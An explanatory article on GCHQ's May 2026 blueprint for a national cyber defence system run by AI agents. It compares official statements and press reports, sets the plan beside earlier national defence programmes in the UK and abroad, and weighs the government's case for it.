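# GCHQ's May 2026 plan for a national cyber defence system run by AI agents

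## What GCHQ announced on 27 May 2026

Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said on 27 May 2026 that the agency had designed a national cyber defence capability built on AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose each action themselves. She was giving GCHQ's first annual lecture, at Bletchley Park. News outlets also reported, though she did not say so in the lecture, that the system should be running within five years, that it would watch for threats to infrastructure, airlines and telecoms companies, and that it would make hacks like the one on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 much less likely.

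GCHQ has not published the system's design. Outsiders know it from a single sentence of the lecture, from details that unnamed officials appear to have given to journalists, and from what ministers and officials said in the months before and after. All of these accounts describe AI agents defending British networks, but they differ on what the agents would do and for whom.

### The agencies and the terms

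GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters) collects signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and protects British systems from spying and sabotage. CyberScoop's *UK spy chief labels AI ‘unstoppable force’* describes it as the UK's largest spy agency. It works alongside the domestic security service, MI5, and the foreign intelligence service, MI6.

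The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a ten-year-old part of GCHQ, does much of the defensive work. It advises organisations on security and handles serious incidents. In *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Dan Jarvis (2026), the security minister at the time, said it had handled over 200 "nationally significant" incidents in the previous year, more than double the year before. The NCSC already does some things on a national scale. It scans millions of ports (the numbered channels on which a computer accepts connections) and runs honeypots, decoy systems that attract attackers, according to The Stack, a technology news site. The NCSC would also deliver the new capability, according to The Record's *Russia conducting daily attacks on UK 'from seabed to cyberspace'*.

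An AI agent can work through a task in several steps, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent investigating a strange login, for example, can pull up the account's history, see which machines the account has touched, compare the pattern with known attacks, and use what it finds to choose its next step. It works through software tools that its operators have connected it to, and those connections limit what it can do. It can lock the account if it has an administrator's rights, but can only write a report if its access is limited to reading the logs. "Agentic AI" is the general name for such systems, and "frontier AI" means the most capable general models available at a given time.

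Officials often refer to "machine speed" without giving an exact threshold. They roughly mean acting within seconds or minutes, without waiting for a person at each step. But a system can raise an alarm within seconds that then sits in a queue until someone reads it, so a promise of machine-speed defence doesn't specify how much the system would do on its own.

Critical national infrastructure means the systems whose loss would seriously harm the country, such as energy, water, health, transport and telecoms. Private companies own and run much of it, so a national system would mostly be defending networks that GCHQ does not own.

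Defenders divide their response to an attack into detection, containment and remediation. Suppose a criminal has bought the password of an engineer at a water company and logs in at three in the morning. Detection means noticing the odd login and raising an alert, which in a large organisation goes to the security operations centre, the team that watches the networks. Containment means stopping the intruder from getting further by locking the engineer's account or cutting the machine off from the others. Remediation means removing the cause by replacing the password, deleting whatever the intruder installed and patching the software that let him move around.

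Mistakes do more harm at some of these steps than at others. A false alert wastes some of an analyst's time, while wrongly disconnecting a machine that controls pumps could interrupt the water supply. Before any intruder appears, defenders can also look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its set-up that an attacker could use.

### One sentence in the lecture

The full text of the lecture, in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026), is about two thousand words long and covers Russia, China, quantum computing, space, encryption and the alliance with the United States. In the one sentence about the blueprint, Keast-Butler said that in the past few months GCHQ had "developed the blueprint for a new national cyber defence capability" that would "hardwire cutting-edge agentic AI into machine speed cyber defence".

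The sentence comes near the end of a passage on frontier AI. Keast-Butler had just said that the newest models were rapidly finding "fault lines" in technologies that everybody relies on, told businesses to act immediately, and called for a rethink of cyber security in a world with AI. After describing the blueprint, she turned to a separate use of AI in GCHQ's intelligence work, where the agency is using frontier models to improve algorithms, translate foreign languages and search through large amounts of data. CyberScoop reported that the agency had spent the last few months developing defensive capabilities with agentic AI and embedding it in its operations, which makes the system sound partly built when it is still a design.

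Keast-Butler's words, taken literally, committed GCHQ to rather little. She said the agency has a design for a national system that relies on AI agents and is meant to be fast. "Hardwire" suggests that the agents would be built into the system, rather than being an assistant that analysts can switch on when they like, but she did not explain the metaphor.

Slightly different versions of the lecture are in circulation. ThePrint described its text as unedited, and Professional Security's *GCHQ on cyber AI* (2026) directed readers to an "as delivered" version on GCHQ's website. ThePrint's text calls China "a tech superpower", whereas The Record, whose reporter filed from Bletchley Park, quoted "a science and tech superpower". So Keast-Butler departed from the script in places. However, the blueprint sentence is the same in ThePrint's text and in the press quotations, apart from a missing "that"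 and a hyphen. Keast-Butler probably did not give the audience a fuller description that reporters failed to quote.

That text contains no five-year target, no mention of airlines or Jaguar Land Rover, no use of the word "shield", and no claim that the system would be the first of its kind.

### Where the other details came from

LBC's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* gives the most additional detail. The radio station's website reported that the agents would watch over critical national infrastructure, as well as airlines, telecoms providers and "other major companies", and would "detect and flag" any threats. It said the system "is hoped to be running" within five years, is "thought to be the first of its kind", and would make breaches like Jaguar Land Rover's "dramatically less likely". LBC did not attribute any of these claims to a source.

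LBC also ran a second article on the lecture, *AI is ‘unstoppable force’ that the UK must harness for good*, with nearly all the same quotations but none of those details. You would expect this if a reporter wrote up the lecture and somebody later added material from elsewhere.

Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Chief Urges Action as AI Reshapes Cyber Threats* comes closest to naming the source. It attributed the list of protected sectors to "briefing details" and the "world-first" label to "officials". Its description of the agents' job matches LBC's almost word for word, so either both outlets used the same briefing material or one drew on the other's report. Press officers at GCHQ or elsewhere in government most likely gave reporters background notes to go with the lecture, but no outlet has named the person or office responsible.

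The notes evidently did not reach every news outlet. The Stack reported that Keast-Butler had given few details and that GCHQ had not answered its email by publication. ITPro's *UK wants an AI-powered anti-hacking system* attributed the five-year target to "reports".

The details may still be true. British officials often brief in this way, and the five-year figure probably reflects what GCHQ was aiming for in May. But no named official is on record giving the figure or making the claim about Jaguar Land Rover, and the exact words of the briefing are unknown. Reports also stated the target with growing certainty. LBC described it as a hope, while Infosecurity Magazine said the system was "expected to be operational" within five years. A day after the lecture, Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* said it was "planned to be up and running". Digital Watch's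 *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* then attached the target to Keast-Butler's own description of the blueprint, as though she had set it. Newsday (2026) was more careful and wrote only that the system was thought to be several years from completion.

Some headlines went further still. TechRadar's *GCHQ debuts world-first AI cyber defense system* is wrong because GCHQ had no system to debut. The Telegraph's *GCHQ puts AI in charge of stopping cyber attacks* opened with the much milder claim that GCHQ would use AI to help stop attacks.

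### What Dan Jarvis promised in April

On 22 April, five weeks before the lecture, Jarvis had told the CYBERUK conference in Glasgow that the government would need to build "national scale, AI powered cyber defence capabilities". These would protect the networks the country most depends on by "autonomously identifying and addressing vulnerabilities", faster and in greater numbers than people could. Jarvis ruled out relying on off-the-shelf products for critical infrastructure, asked the frontier AI companies to develop the technology jointly with the government, and said a formal agenda would follow "in due course".

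The wording was deliberate, since the UK Government used the same phrase in the press release accompanying the speech. But Hansard's *National Security* (2026) records that when Jarvis answered questions in the House of Commons the next day, he spoke only of "national-scale AI cyber-defence capabilities". He did not say what they would do or how independently they would act.

The name "shield" also dates from April, but it does not come from the minister's text. Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* reported that the capability "has been dubbed" the national cyber shield, without attributing the name to anyone. By the end of May, Computer Weekly was reporting that Jarvis himself had announced a "national cyber shield". The NCSC adopted a version of the name in July, when it published plans for a programme called Cyber Shield.

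In Glasgow, Jarvis cited the attack on Jaguar Land Rover as an example of the damage hackers do. He compared it to hundreds of masked criminals smashing up car dealerships. He did not say that the new capabilities would have prevented it; that connection appears in the May reports.

Keast-Butler did not say that the May blueprint was what Jarvis had promised in April. Computer Weekly assumed that it was and reported the lecture as a confirmation of existing plans. The assumption is reasonable, since the two announcements were close together and both described AI-driven defence on a national scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* later traced July's programme back to the May lecture. If all three are one project, its description changed noticeably between April and May.

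### Flagging a threat and fixing a weakness

The main descriptions of the system look like this side by side.

| Source | What the AI agents would do | Whom they would protect | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis, 22 April | Identify and address vulnerabilities, autonomously | The "most critical networks" | No date |
| Keast-Butler's lecture, in ThePrint | "Machine speed cyber defence" | No sectors named | No date |
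| LBC | "Detect and flag" threats | Critical national infrastructure, airlines, telecoms firms, other major companies | Within five years (hope) |
| Infosecurity Magazine | "Detect and flag" threats | Critical national infrastructure, airlines, telecoms firms | Within five years (expectation) |
| The Record | Detect and respond to attacks faster than people can | No sectors named | "Blueprint stage", no date |
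| Computer Weekly, May | Identify threats; also a government vision of AI that repairs vulnerabilities | Energy, water, healthcare, transport, financial services | Within five years (plan) |
| Newsday | Protect against cyber attacks | Infrastructure and businesses | Several years away |

If an agent only detects and flags, somebody in a security operations centre still has to read the alert, decide whether it is real, and lock the account or disconnect the machine from the network. Fast detection helps little if nobody is on duty or the team has hundreds of other alerts to get through. The system Jarvis described would avoid this delay, because addressing vulnerabilities autonomously means making changes without waiting for a person. The Record's phrase "detect and respond" falls somewhere between the two, since responding could cover anything from gathering evidence for an analyst to shutting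 down part of a network.

Jarvis did not say what he meant by "addressing" a flaw. Computer Weekly paraphrased it in April as "repair", which is the natural reading and usually means changing the code or installing a patch. But an agent could also address a flaw by closing the port attackers use to reach it, or by switching off the affected feature until a patch is ready. These measures are easier to undo than a change to the code, though they can still break something that a hospital or a railway depends on.

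Another difference is that Jarvis talked about vulnerabilities in April, while the May briefing was about threats. To find a vulnerability, an agent examines code, settings and exposed machines for flaws that may have gone unused for years. It finds an intruder by examining behaviour, such as logins, data transfers and programs starting up where they normally do not. The water company in the earlier example might have had no software flaws, and a search for bugs would have missed the criminal because he had a valid password. But a system that watches only for suspicious behaviour does nothing about an unpatched server until somebody attacks it.

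Government specialists treat these as separate uses of AI. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a blog post by the NCSC and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, lists system hardening and better threat detection as two different ways AI can help defenders. SecurityWeek's list of the capabilities the NCSC set out for Cyber Shield in July also has "vulnerability discovery and mitigation" and "coordinated detection and response" as separate items.

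The blueprint may have covered both jobs from the start, and the briefing may have described only the more modest one. The July plan fits this reading, since according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*, the agents would first identify vulnerabilities and threats and only later move towards automated remediation. "Detect and flag" would then describe the system's early years and "addressing" its eventual aim. This would make the two accounts compatible, but it is inferred from later documents, and GCHQ did not give this explanation in May.

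The lists of protected organisations also differ. LBC listed airlines and telecoms companies separately from critical national infrastructure, while ITPro counted them as part of it. Computer Weekly named five sectors, including transport, which may cover airlines, but did not mention telecoms. TechRadar listed infrastructure, telecoms providers and other firms "of high national value".

Whether the system would protect Jaguar Land Rover depends on which list is correct. A carmaker is not in energy, water, healthcare, transport services or finance, so it would be protected only if the system actually covers "other major companies", the last and least specific item on LBC's list. Computer Weekly gave the narrower list, but in the next paragraph cited the Jaguar Land Rover attack as an example of what the project should protect infrastructure from.

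### What officials left unsaid

No official said in April or May how much the system would cost. Jarvis announced £90 million in the same speech in which he promised AI-powered defences, but that money is not for the system. According to the UK Government, it goes to cyber resilience over three years, including among small and medium-sized businesses, through existing schemes of the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

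The choice of suppliers was also open. After the Glasgow speech, the government was asked in Parliament what criteria it would use to pick AI companies for the work. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at the science department, gave none in his written reply, *Cybersecurity* (2026). He wrote on 29 April that the government was still considering "a range of options" and that any formal arrangement would respect legal, commercial and national security requirements. He gave the same paragraph in answer to a separate question about whether talks had begun with the AI companies at the conference. Keast-Butler spoke in May of "new partnerships with frontier AI labs" but did not tie them to the blueprint.

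Keast-Butler also did not mention legal powers. An agent that locks accounts or alters software inside a private company's network needs either the company's consent or legal authority to act without it. Parliament was already considering the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would reform the 2018 security regulations for network and information systems. POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, recorded that the bill had reached report stage in the Commons that May. Keast-Butler did not refer to the bill or say whether the new capability would need powers beyond it.

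Neither Jarvis nor Keast-Butler said whether a power company or an airline could refuse to let the agents in, whether it would have to share its data with GCHQ, or who would pay if an agent broke something. They also did not say how the agents and a company's own security team would divide the work, or which actions would need a person's approval. The government's other requests to business that spring were voluntary. Jarvis invited companies to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge, and Keast-Butler urged them to act.

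Ministers did not fill these gaps in the weeks after the lecture. On 8 June Jarvis, by then defence secretary, answered a written question about AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure. His reply in *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026) mentioned the £90 million and the pledge but not the blueprint.

The five-year target is for the system to be "running", but officials did not say how many networks it would have to cover, or what the agents would have to do unaided, before GCHQ could call it operational. The term might apply to a service that sends alerts to analysts in a few government departments, or to one that patches the software of power stations across the country overnight.

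## Earlier national defence systems and the claim to be first

LBC reported that the planned system was thought to be the first of its kind in the world. ITPro made the narrower claim that it was the first AI-powered national shield any country had publicly announced. Neither outlet compared the plan with any other country's.

Whether the claim is true depends on what "its kind" means. Britain has had automatic cyber defences on a national scale for about ten years, and Israel announced a national system that uses AI in 2022. The new element in the May blueprint is AI agents, so any claim to be first has to rest on them.

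### Blocking and removing malicious sites

The NCSC has run a set of services called Active Cyber Defence since 2016. They deal with common attacks such as phishing, in which criminals use fake messages and websites to trick people into giving up passwords. The NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence*, a report on the programme's work in 2022, gives the aim as protecting most people from most of the harm of most attacks, most of the time, and argues that only automation could reach enough people.

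One of the services, Protective DNS, stops public bodies' computers from connecting to websites on a list of malicious sites. When somebody opens a website, the computer first looks up the site's name in the Domain Name System (DNS) to get the numerical address it needs to connect. Protective DNS does these lookups for public bodies and withholds the address if the name is on the list.

Blocking DNS lookups also works against malicious software that has already got in. IcedID, which played a part in several ransomware attacks in 2022, typically uses DNS to find its operators' server. Blocking the lookup can cut it off from that server before anyone steals or encrypts data. No analyst has to approve each block, so this is already a form of containment at machine speed, though a very simple one that only checks whether a name is on a list.

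In 2022 Protective DNS handled 810 billion lookups for more than 1,200 organisations and blocked 11 billion of them. There were far fewer than 11 billion attacks, because a single phone infected with Flubot, which tries one address after another until a server answers, often made more than 20,000 lookups a day. The NCSC also suspected that organisations' own security equipment caused many of the other blocks. HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says*, which covers the NCSC's 2025 annual review, reports that over 13,000 schools were using the service.

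People were more involved in deciding what went on the list. Nominet, the company that ran the service for the NCSC in 2022, wrote software that searched newly observed domain names for misspelt brands and other suspicious features, and passed the likely ones to analysts. In the last two months of 2022, the service used the resulting list to block over 20,000 domains that none of its other sources had identified. The confirmed sites also became training data for machine-learning models that looked for more phishing sites automatically. So a national defence service in Britain was using AI by 2022, if AI includes this older kind of machine learning.

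The NCSC extended the filtering to the general public in May 2024 through Share and Defend. Telecoms companies load the NCSC's lists into their own filters, so a customer who taps a link in a scam text never reaches the site, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's Cyber Service for Telcos Blocks One Billion Malicious Site Attempts*. Computer Weekly's *BT has now blocked over a billion clicks to malicious websites* reports that the scheme covered 46 million mobile users and 12 million fixed-line subscribers by April 2026. Each company chooses which sites to block.

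Filtering only helps people whose lookups go through the filter, whereas the Takedown service tries to remove malicious sites for everyone. Netcraft, the NCSC's contractor, finds a site and notifies its owner or hosting company, which then has to remove it. *Minister calls on business leaders to act now against cyber risks*, a government speech from October 2025, reported that the service had removed over 1.2 million phishing campaigns in total, half of them within an hour of detection. Netcraft must automate most of the searching and notifying at that volume, but removal depends on the owner or host, and some hosts are slow. In 2022 the median phishing page hosted in the UK stayed up for 7 hours and the median fake shop for 414 hours, or more than two weeks.

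Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) credits takedowns with helping to cut the UK's share of the world's phishing pages from 5% in 2016 to 1–2% today. The NCSC measured a similar fall up to 2022 but said it could not attribute the trend directly to the takedown service. The NCSC's caution seems right, because criminals may have moved to hosts in other countries, which would lower the UK's share without reducing the number of fake sites British people see.

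### Warning organisations and scanning for weaknesses

An organisation using the Early Warning service registers its internet addresses and domain names, and the NCSC's software compares them with the millions of reports it receives every day about infected machines, suspicious traffic and exposed services. The service sends the organisation a daily notification of any matches but doesn't block or remove anything.

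The NCSC published its latest figures in November 2026. Over twelve months it matched and sent more than 50 million events, and enrolment rose by 52%, according to *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by techUK, the technology industry's trade association. The previous year's review counted 13,178 organisations, so about 20,000 should now be enrolled if the percentage starts from that figure. The number of events is a poor measure of the number of break-ins, because an event can be as minor as a service left visible from the internet. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reported a more useful figure of 8,500 organisations that the service had notified of suspected compromises.

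There is some evidence that the warnings work. In 2022 the NCSC looked at organisations that had left Remote Desktop, a Windows service for controlling a computer from elsewhere, open to the internet. Early Warning users who received an alert left it open for 19.7 days on average, compared with 49.3 days at addresses that did not belong to users. Organisations that sign up for security warnings are probably more careful to begin with, so the alerts can't account for the whole difference. The warning goes out automatically, but somebody still has to read it and act on it, and 19.7 days is a long time to leave open a service that ransomware gangs commonly use to get in.

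The NCSC also scans internet-facing systems across the UK on a regular schedule. According to its guidance for system owners, the probes contact a server much as a web browser would and examine the reply. If the reply contains the version number of a program with a known flaw, the NCSC can tell that the server is vulnerable. The scanner doesn't repair anything, and owners can opt out.

Until recently organisations could also sign up for Web Check, which scanned their websites for common problems. In 2022 it found over 12,000 urgent problems, and users resolved 95% of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Set to Retire Web Check and Mail Check Tools* (2025) reported that the NCSC had nevertheless decided to retire the service by 31 March 2026. The decision followed a policy that two senior NCSC officials, Whitehouse and Ellison, had set out in *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0* (2024). The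 agency would build only what the market could not, and would try to hand over most of its successful new services within three years.

A newer pilot, the Proactive Notifications Service, covers organisations that have not signed up for any service. Netcraft uses public information such as version numbers to find software with known vulnerabilities and alerts the owners, according to Cyber Security News' *NCSC New Proactive Notifications Service Reports Vulnerabilities to System Owners*.

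The most recent results for scanning come from a separate government service that continuously checks more than 6,000 public bodies and tracks each vulnerability until somebody fixes it. CSO Online's *Vulnerability monitoring service secures public-sector websites faster* (2026) reported that the median time to fix a general vulnerability had fallen from 53 days to 32. For vulnerabilities in DNS settings, the average fell from 50 days to eight. Even with continuous automatic scanning, half of the general vulnerabilities still took more than a month to fix.

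A case from 2022 gives a better idea of what AI agents might add. The NCSC has a monitoring program on some government computers, which it calls a "software agent", though it is not an AI agent. Through this program, NCSC staff noticed a script on one department's machine collecting information about domain controllers, the servers that manage logins across a network. The script could have been part of an administrator's routine work, so they asked the department. It was not, and the machine was quarantined.

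The filter, the alerts and the scanner could not have settled that question, because they only compare names, addresses and version numbers with lists. An AI agent with the right access could have checked for itself whether any maintenance was under way. If the blueprint describes agents that do this across many organisations, it goes well beyond Active Cyber Defence.

### National systems abroad

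Whitehouse and Ellison wrote that many countries had adopted the idea of Active Cyber Defence. The United States had already started its own system, EINSTEIN, in the early 2000s to monitor traffic at federal civilian agencies. The early versions recorded traffic and raised alerts, and from 2013 a newer version could also block some malicious emails and DNS lookups. EINSTEIN relied mainly on signatures, which are patterns from earlier attacks, so it was weak against new attacks.

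A companion American programme, Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, dates from 2012. It gives federal agencies tools to list the devices on their networks and find unpatched software, but the agencies do most of the mitigation themselves. Both programmes protect the federal government's own networks, whereas the British plan is also supposed to cover private companies.

Israel's Cyber Dome is a more serious problem for the claim to be first. Gaby Portnoy, then head of the Israel National Cyber Directorate, announced it in June 2022 as a national system that would use large amounts of data and AI to detect, analyse and mitigate threats in real time. The British press described GCHQ's plan in similar terms four years later. Portnoy promised that the system would act on threats as well as warn of them, but he did not say how much it would do without a person.

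The European Union used the word "shield" before Britain did. In April 2023 the European Commission proposed a "European Cyber Shield", a network of national and cross-border security centres that would use AI and data analysis to detect threats. The resulting law, the Cyber Solidarity Act, came into force in February 2025 and renamed the network the European Cybersecurity Alert System. The new name is more accurate because the centres collect and share information about threats, while others act on it. Countries choose whether to take part.

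American researchers had also shown that software could defend itself without human help. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which machines found and patched flaws in programs while attacking one another. A later DARPA contest, which ended in August 2025, used modern AI models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. Neither put a system in charge of defending a country's networks, but the two contests show that GCHQ did not originate the idea of a government-backed AI system that fixes vulnerabilities by itself.

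### What could still be a first

None of these national systems was originally designed around AI agents, and most are older than the current kind of agent. The European Commission has since presented an Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI. *Cyber security* (2026), a regulatory update from the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists the plan among the developments of July, two months after the lecture. GCHQ may therefore have been the first agency to announce a national cyber defence design built on AI agents.

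That is plausible, but the officials who briefed reporters evidently did not list the countries they had considered, and governments keep much of this work secret. Another country could have a similar plan that it has described in even less detail than GCHQ did, or only in its own language. ITPro's version of the claim is too broad, because it covers any national shield powered by AI, and Israel announced one in 2022.

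Even if GCHQ was the first to announce such a design, another country could be the first to run one, because the British target was five years away.

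## The government's case for AI agents at national scale

Whether or not Britain was first, its officials argue that the country needs a national system run by AI agents. Jarvis made most of the argument in Glasgow in April. Keast-Butler, the NCSC and the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, added to it over the following months. In its strongest form it goes like this:

1. AI finds flaws in software faster than people can patch them.
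2. Attackers who use AI will move too fast for a person to approve every defensive step.
3. Each organisation sees only the part of an attack that reaches its own network.
4. The state has classified intelligence about attackers that companies lack.
5. Commercial products alone will not protect critical infrastructure.
6. The government and AI developers should therefore build a shared system together.

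### Too many flaws and too little time

Jarvis told the conference that AI was "finding vulnerabilities in critical systems faster than any human team can patch them". As evidence, he cited Claude Mythos, a model the American company Anthropic had revealed that month. He said that in testing it had found thousands of flaws in major operating systems that the software's makers did not yet know about, known as zero-day vulnerabilities. Human experts and automated tools had missed some of them for over two decades. Keast-Butler made the same point more vaguely in May, when she spoke of AI finding "fault lines".

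Better bug-finding could also help defenders. In an FBI podcast episode recorded a week after the conference (*Season 2, Episode 7*), Horne explained that software makers can use the same models to remove flaws before release, so new code should eventually be safer than today's. But the code that organisations already run never went through that process, so they will have to install a lot of security updates in a short time, which the NCSC calls a "patch wave".

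Many organisations are badly placed to deal with it. On the same podcast Brett Leatherman, who runs the FBI's cyber division, cited a report by the telecoms company Verizon, which found that the median time to fully patch a flaw attackers were known to be using had risen from 32 days to 43 in a year. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), the NCSC concluded in its latest annual review that finding every flaw and patching it manually could not keep pace with the speed at which machines discover them. The NCSC expected automated fixes to help, but not to make systems with insecure foundations safe.

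The argument about time is less complete. Jarvis said that Britain could not fight "a machine-speed threat with human-speed bureaucracy", but didn't say which human decisions were too slow. The NCSC was more specific in July, when it said that AI could already cut the time needed for reconnaissance (studying a target before attacking it) and the search for vulnerabilities from weeks to minutes, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*.

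Both activities mostly happen before the break-in, when the defender often sees nothing. An attacker who chooses a target in ten minutes instead of three weeks can attack sooner and more often, but may still take as long to move through the network. People become too slow to approve each defensive step only if the later stages of an attack also speed up. The NCSC said attackers could speed up those stages, which is a separate claim from the one about reconnaissance.

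### Seeing the whole attack

Much of what officials propose implicitly assumes that a single organisation sees too little on its own. On the podcast Horne divided cyberspace into three parts. The "near space" is the systems of companies and infrastructure operators, the "mid-space" is the cloud and telecoms networks they all rely on, and the "far space" is where British agencies disrupt the attackers themselves. Defenders have tended to treat these separately. Horne thinks AI could let them detect something in one part and act on it in another, in real time and across the whole country.

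Share and Defend, the link-blocking scheme, already does this for malicious websites. For break-ins, the NCSC runs "Trust Groups", in which security chiefs from the same sector exchange information and the NCSC adds its own. During the 2025 wave of attacks on retailers, it used the groups to tell other companies what to look for at their IT help desks. Such warnings work only if somebody reads them and changes how the help desk works.

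Under the July plan, AI agents themselves would pass on the warnings. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that agents would need to share insight across organisations and use what they learn from one another to detect and contain threats. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026), his requirements also include a way to quickly apply a measure across the country, such as blocking a malicious domain.

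An invented example gives an idea of how much this could help. Suppose a gang attacks forty electricity and water companies one after another with the same trick. A caller pretends to be an engineer who has lost his phone, persuades the help desk to reset the engineer's password, and registers a new phone to receive the login codes. Each company has a 30% chance of spotting the trick in time. If the companies defend themselves separately, the gang gets into about 28 of the forty.

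Now suppose the first company to spot the trick has an agent that sends the pattern to agents at all the others. Those agents then refuse to register a new phone after a password reset until a manager confirms it. On average, the gang gets into only about 2.3 companies (0.7 divided by 0.3) before one catches it, and fails at every company after that.

The example favours the system by assuming that the block always works, that the gang never changes its method, and that it calls the companies one at a time. If the gang called all forty on the same morning, the warning would come too late to help any of them, and the gang would again get into about 28. The best argument for machine speed is probably that a warning is only useful if it reaches the next company before the attackers do, and attackers with AI can try many companies at once. But a mistaken warning would spread just as fast and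 could stop real engineers at forty companies from logging in.

### Why officials want more than a commercial product

A security company with thousands of customers can also notice an attack on one of them and protect the rest, so scale alone doesn't require a government system. The case for one depends heavily on what the government could add.

Jarvis's main answer was "sovereign classified intelligence", which he said industry could not replicate. Horne said on the FBI's podcast that the NCSC, as part of GCHQ, generates intelligence on the country's cyber adversaries. He wanted as little distance as possible between learning of an attack and acting on it.

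Secret intelligence would probably help most against states that break in and then wait. In a lecture in June, Horne said that adversaries were gaining footholds in the technology behind critical infrastructure, which they could use to cause mass disruption in a conflict. His clearest example was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked campaign against American infrastructure. Commercial detection products have little activity to detect when an intruder does almost nothing for months, but GCHQ might know which servers the intruder uses or what equipment he is after.

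Such knowledge is hard to share. The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that British intelligence has said little about these intrusions, partly because acknowledging them might help the intruders. A government system could perhaps block a server without telling the company why. Jarvis did not explain how classified information would reach agents on private networks, or how the government would stop attackers from inferring what GCHQ knew from what the agents blocked.

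He also said little about what is wrong with commercial tools. He called the AI companies' new defensive products "highly valuable" for the broader economy, but said that critical infrastructure needed "a fundamentally different approach". Besides the tools' lack of classified intelligence, he may have been thinking that no vendor can coordinate every operator, because operators buy from different vendors.

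The planned capability could include foreign technology, despite the objection to off-the-shelf products. The NCSC calls the capability "sovereign", but Keast-Butler said in her lecture, according to the text in ThePrint, that sovereignty "doesn't have to mean" made in the UK, as long as the country manages its supply chains, dependencies and data carefully.

Officials also do not think the state could build the system by itself. Jarvis justified his call for joint development by saying that industry had the commercial agility and engineering talent that government lacked. Haigh wrote that neither the NCSC nor the government as a whole could develop and operate it alone. By November the two sides had roughly divided the work. According to techUK's summary of the annual review, the NCSC provides the core platform and the data, and industry builds the defensive tools.

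This makes the contrast with commercial products less sharp than it sounded in April. Companies would still make the tools, and the government would supply the shared platform and data. According to Conventus Law, the NCSC also wants owners to control their agents, so an electricity company would keep authority over the agents on its own network.

### The incident counts

Officials often cite the NCSC's incident figures as evidence of urgency. Jarvis's "over 200" nationally significant incidents were the 204 (about four a week) that the NCSC handled in the twelve months to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* (2025).

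The European's *UK faces surge in major cyber attacks, NCSC warns* (2025) describes "nationally significant" incidents as those that could disrupt critical services, compromise sensitive data, or affect large parts of the public or the economy. An incident can therefore qualify without having done great damage. The NCSC put 18 of that year's incidents in the more serious "highly significant" category, which Professional Security's *Comments on NCSC 2025 review* (2025) describes as attacks with a serious impact on central government, essential services, a large share of the population or the economy.

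In April 2026 Horne said that the rate had stayed fairly steady and that hostile governments were now behind most of the incidents, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). In June he said that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its "supporting ecosystem" in a year, and that it believed about 75% of them had links to states. These figures appear in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026), published by RUSI, the defence think tank that hosted his lecture.

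| Period | Incidents | What the NCSC counted |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months to August 2024 | 89 | Nationally significant incidents |
| Twelve months to August 2025 | 204 | Nationally significant incidents |
| Twelve months to May 2026 | More than 200 | Incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem |
| Twelve months to August 2026 | 80 | Nationally significant incidents |

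The two figures of around 200 cover different periods and different kinds of incident, and the 75% applies only to the infrastructure count. Many of the infrastructure incidents were probably not nationally significant, because the NCSC classed only 80 incidents of any kind that way in the twelve months to August 2026, and the infrastructure count covers nine of those months.

The NCSC's latest count, published in November, does not fit the official argument well. It recorded 80 incidents in a year, or about one and a half a week, a fall of 61%. That is also hard to reconcile with what Horne said in April. If the NCSC had been handling four incidents a week since the start of September, it would have reached about 130 by the time he spoke, which is more than the total for the whole year. He may have been using an average that went back into the summer of 2025, or the NCSC may since have changed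 how it grades incidents.

techUK's summary gives no reason for the fall. The number of incidents needing the NCSC's support fell much less, from 429 to the 337 that ITPro reported. A change in grading would explain that pattern, but so would a year in which attackers did less serious damage.

Despite the lower figure, Horne warned in November of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. The official case was always partly a forecast, so one quieter year doesn't refute it.

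The incident counts are not good evidence about AI. In its April press release, the UK Government mentioned the doubling of incidents and attackers' growing use of automated AI in the same sentence, but did not say how many of the incidents had involved AI. The figures show that Britain faces serious attacks, many of them from states, but not whether AI agents would stop more of them than a larger team of analysts would.

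### The disputed premises

The least controversial parts of the argument are the value of sharing warnings and the state's advantage in secret intelligence. The part about speed is much more disputed. Asokan (2026) reported in *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* that the NCSC had not yet detected attacks by fully autonomous AI systems. According to techUK's summary of the NCSC's November review, none of the AI use the NCSC had observed in real attacks had made a new class of attack possible.

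Some practitioners doubt that the system would address how most organisations get hacked. Michael Jepson of the security company CybaVerse told Computer Weekly that today's victims were mostly failing at basics such as strong passwords, and were not typically falling to sophisticated AI-driven attacks. Horne agrees with much of this, and told the FBI's podcast that attackers take the easiest path, which often means finding a default password rather than a new vulnerability.

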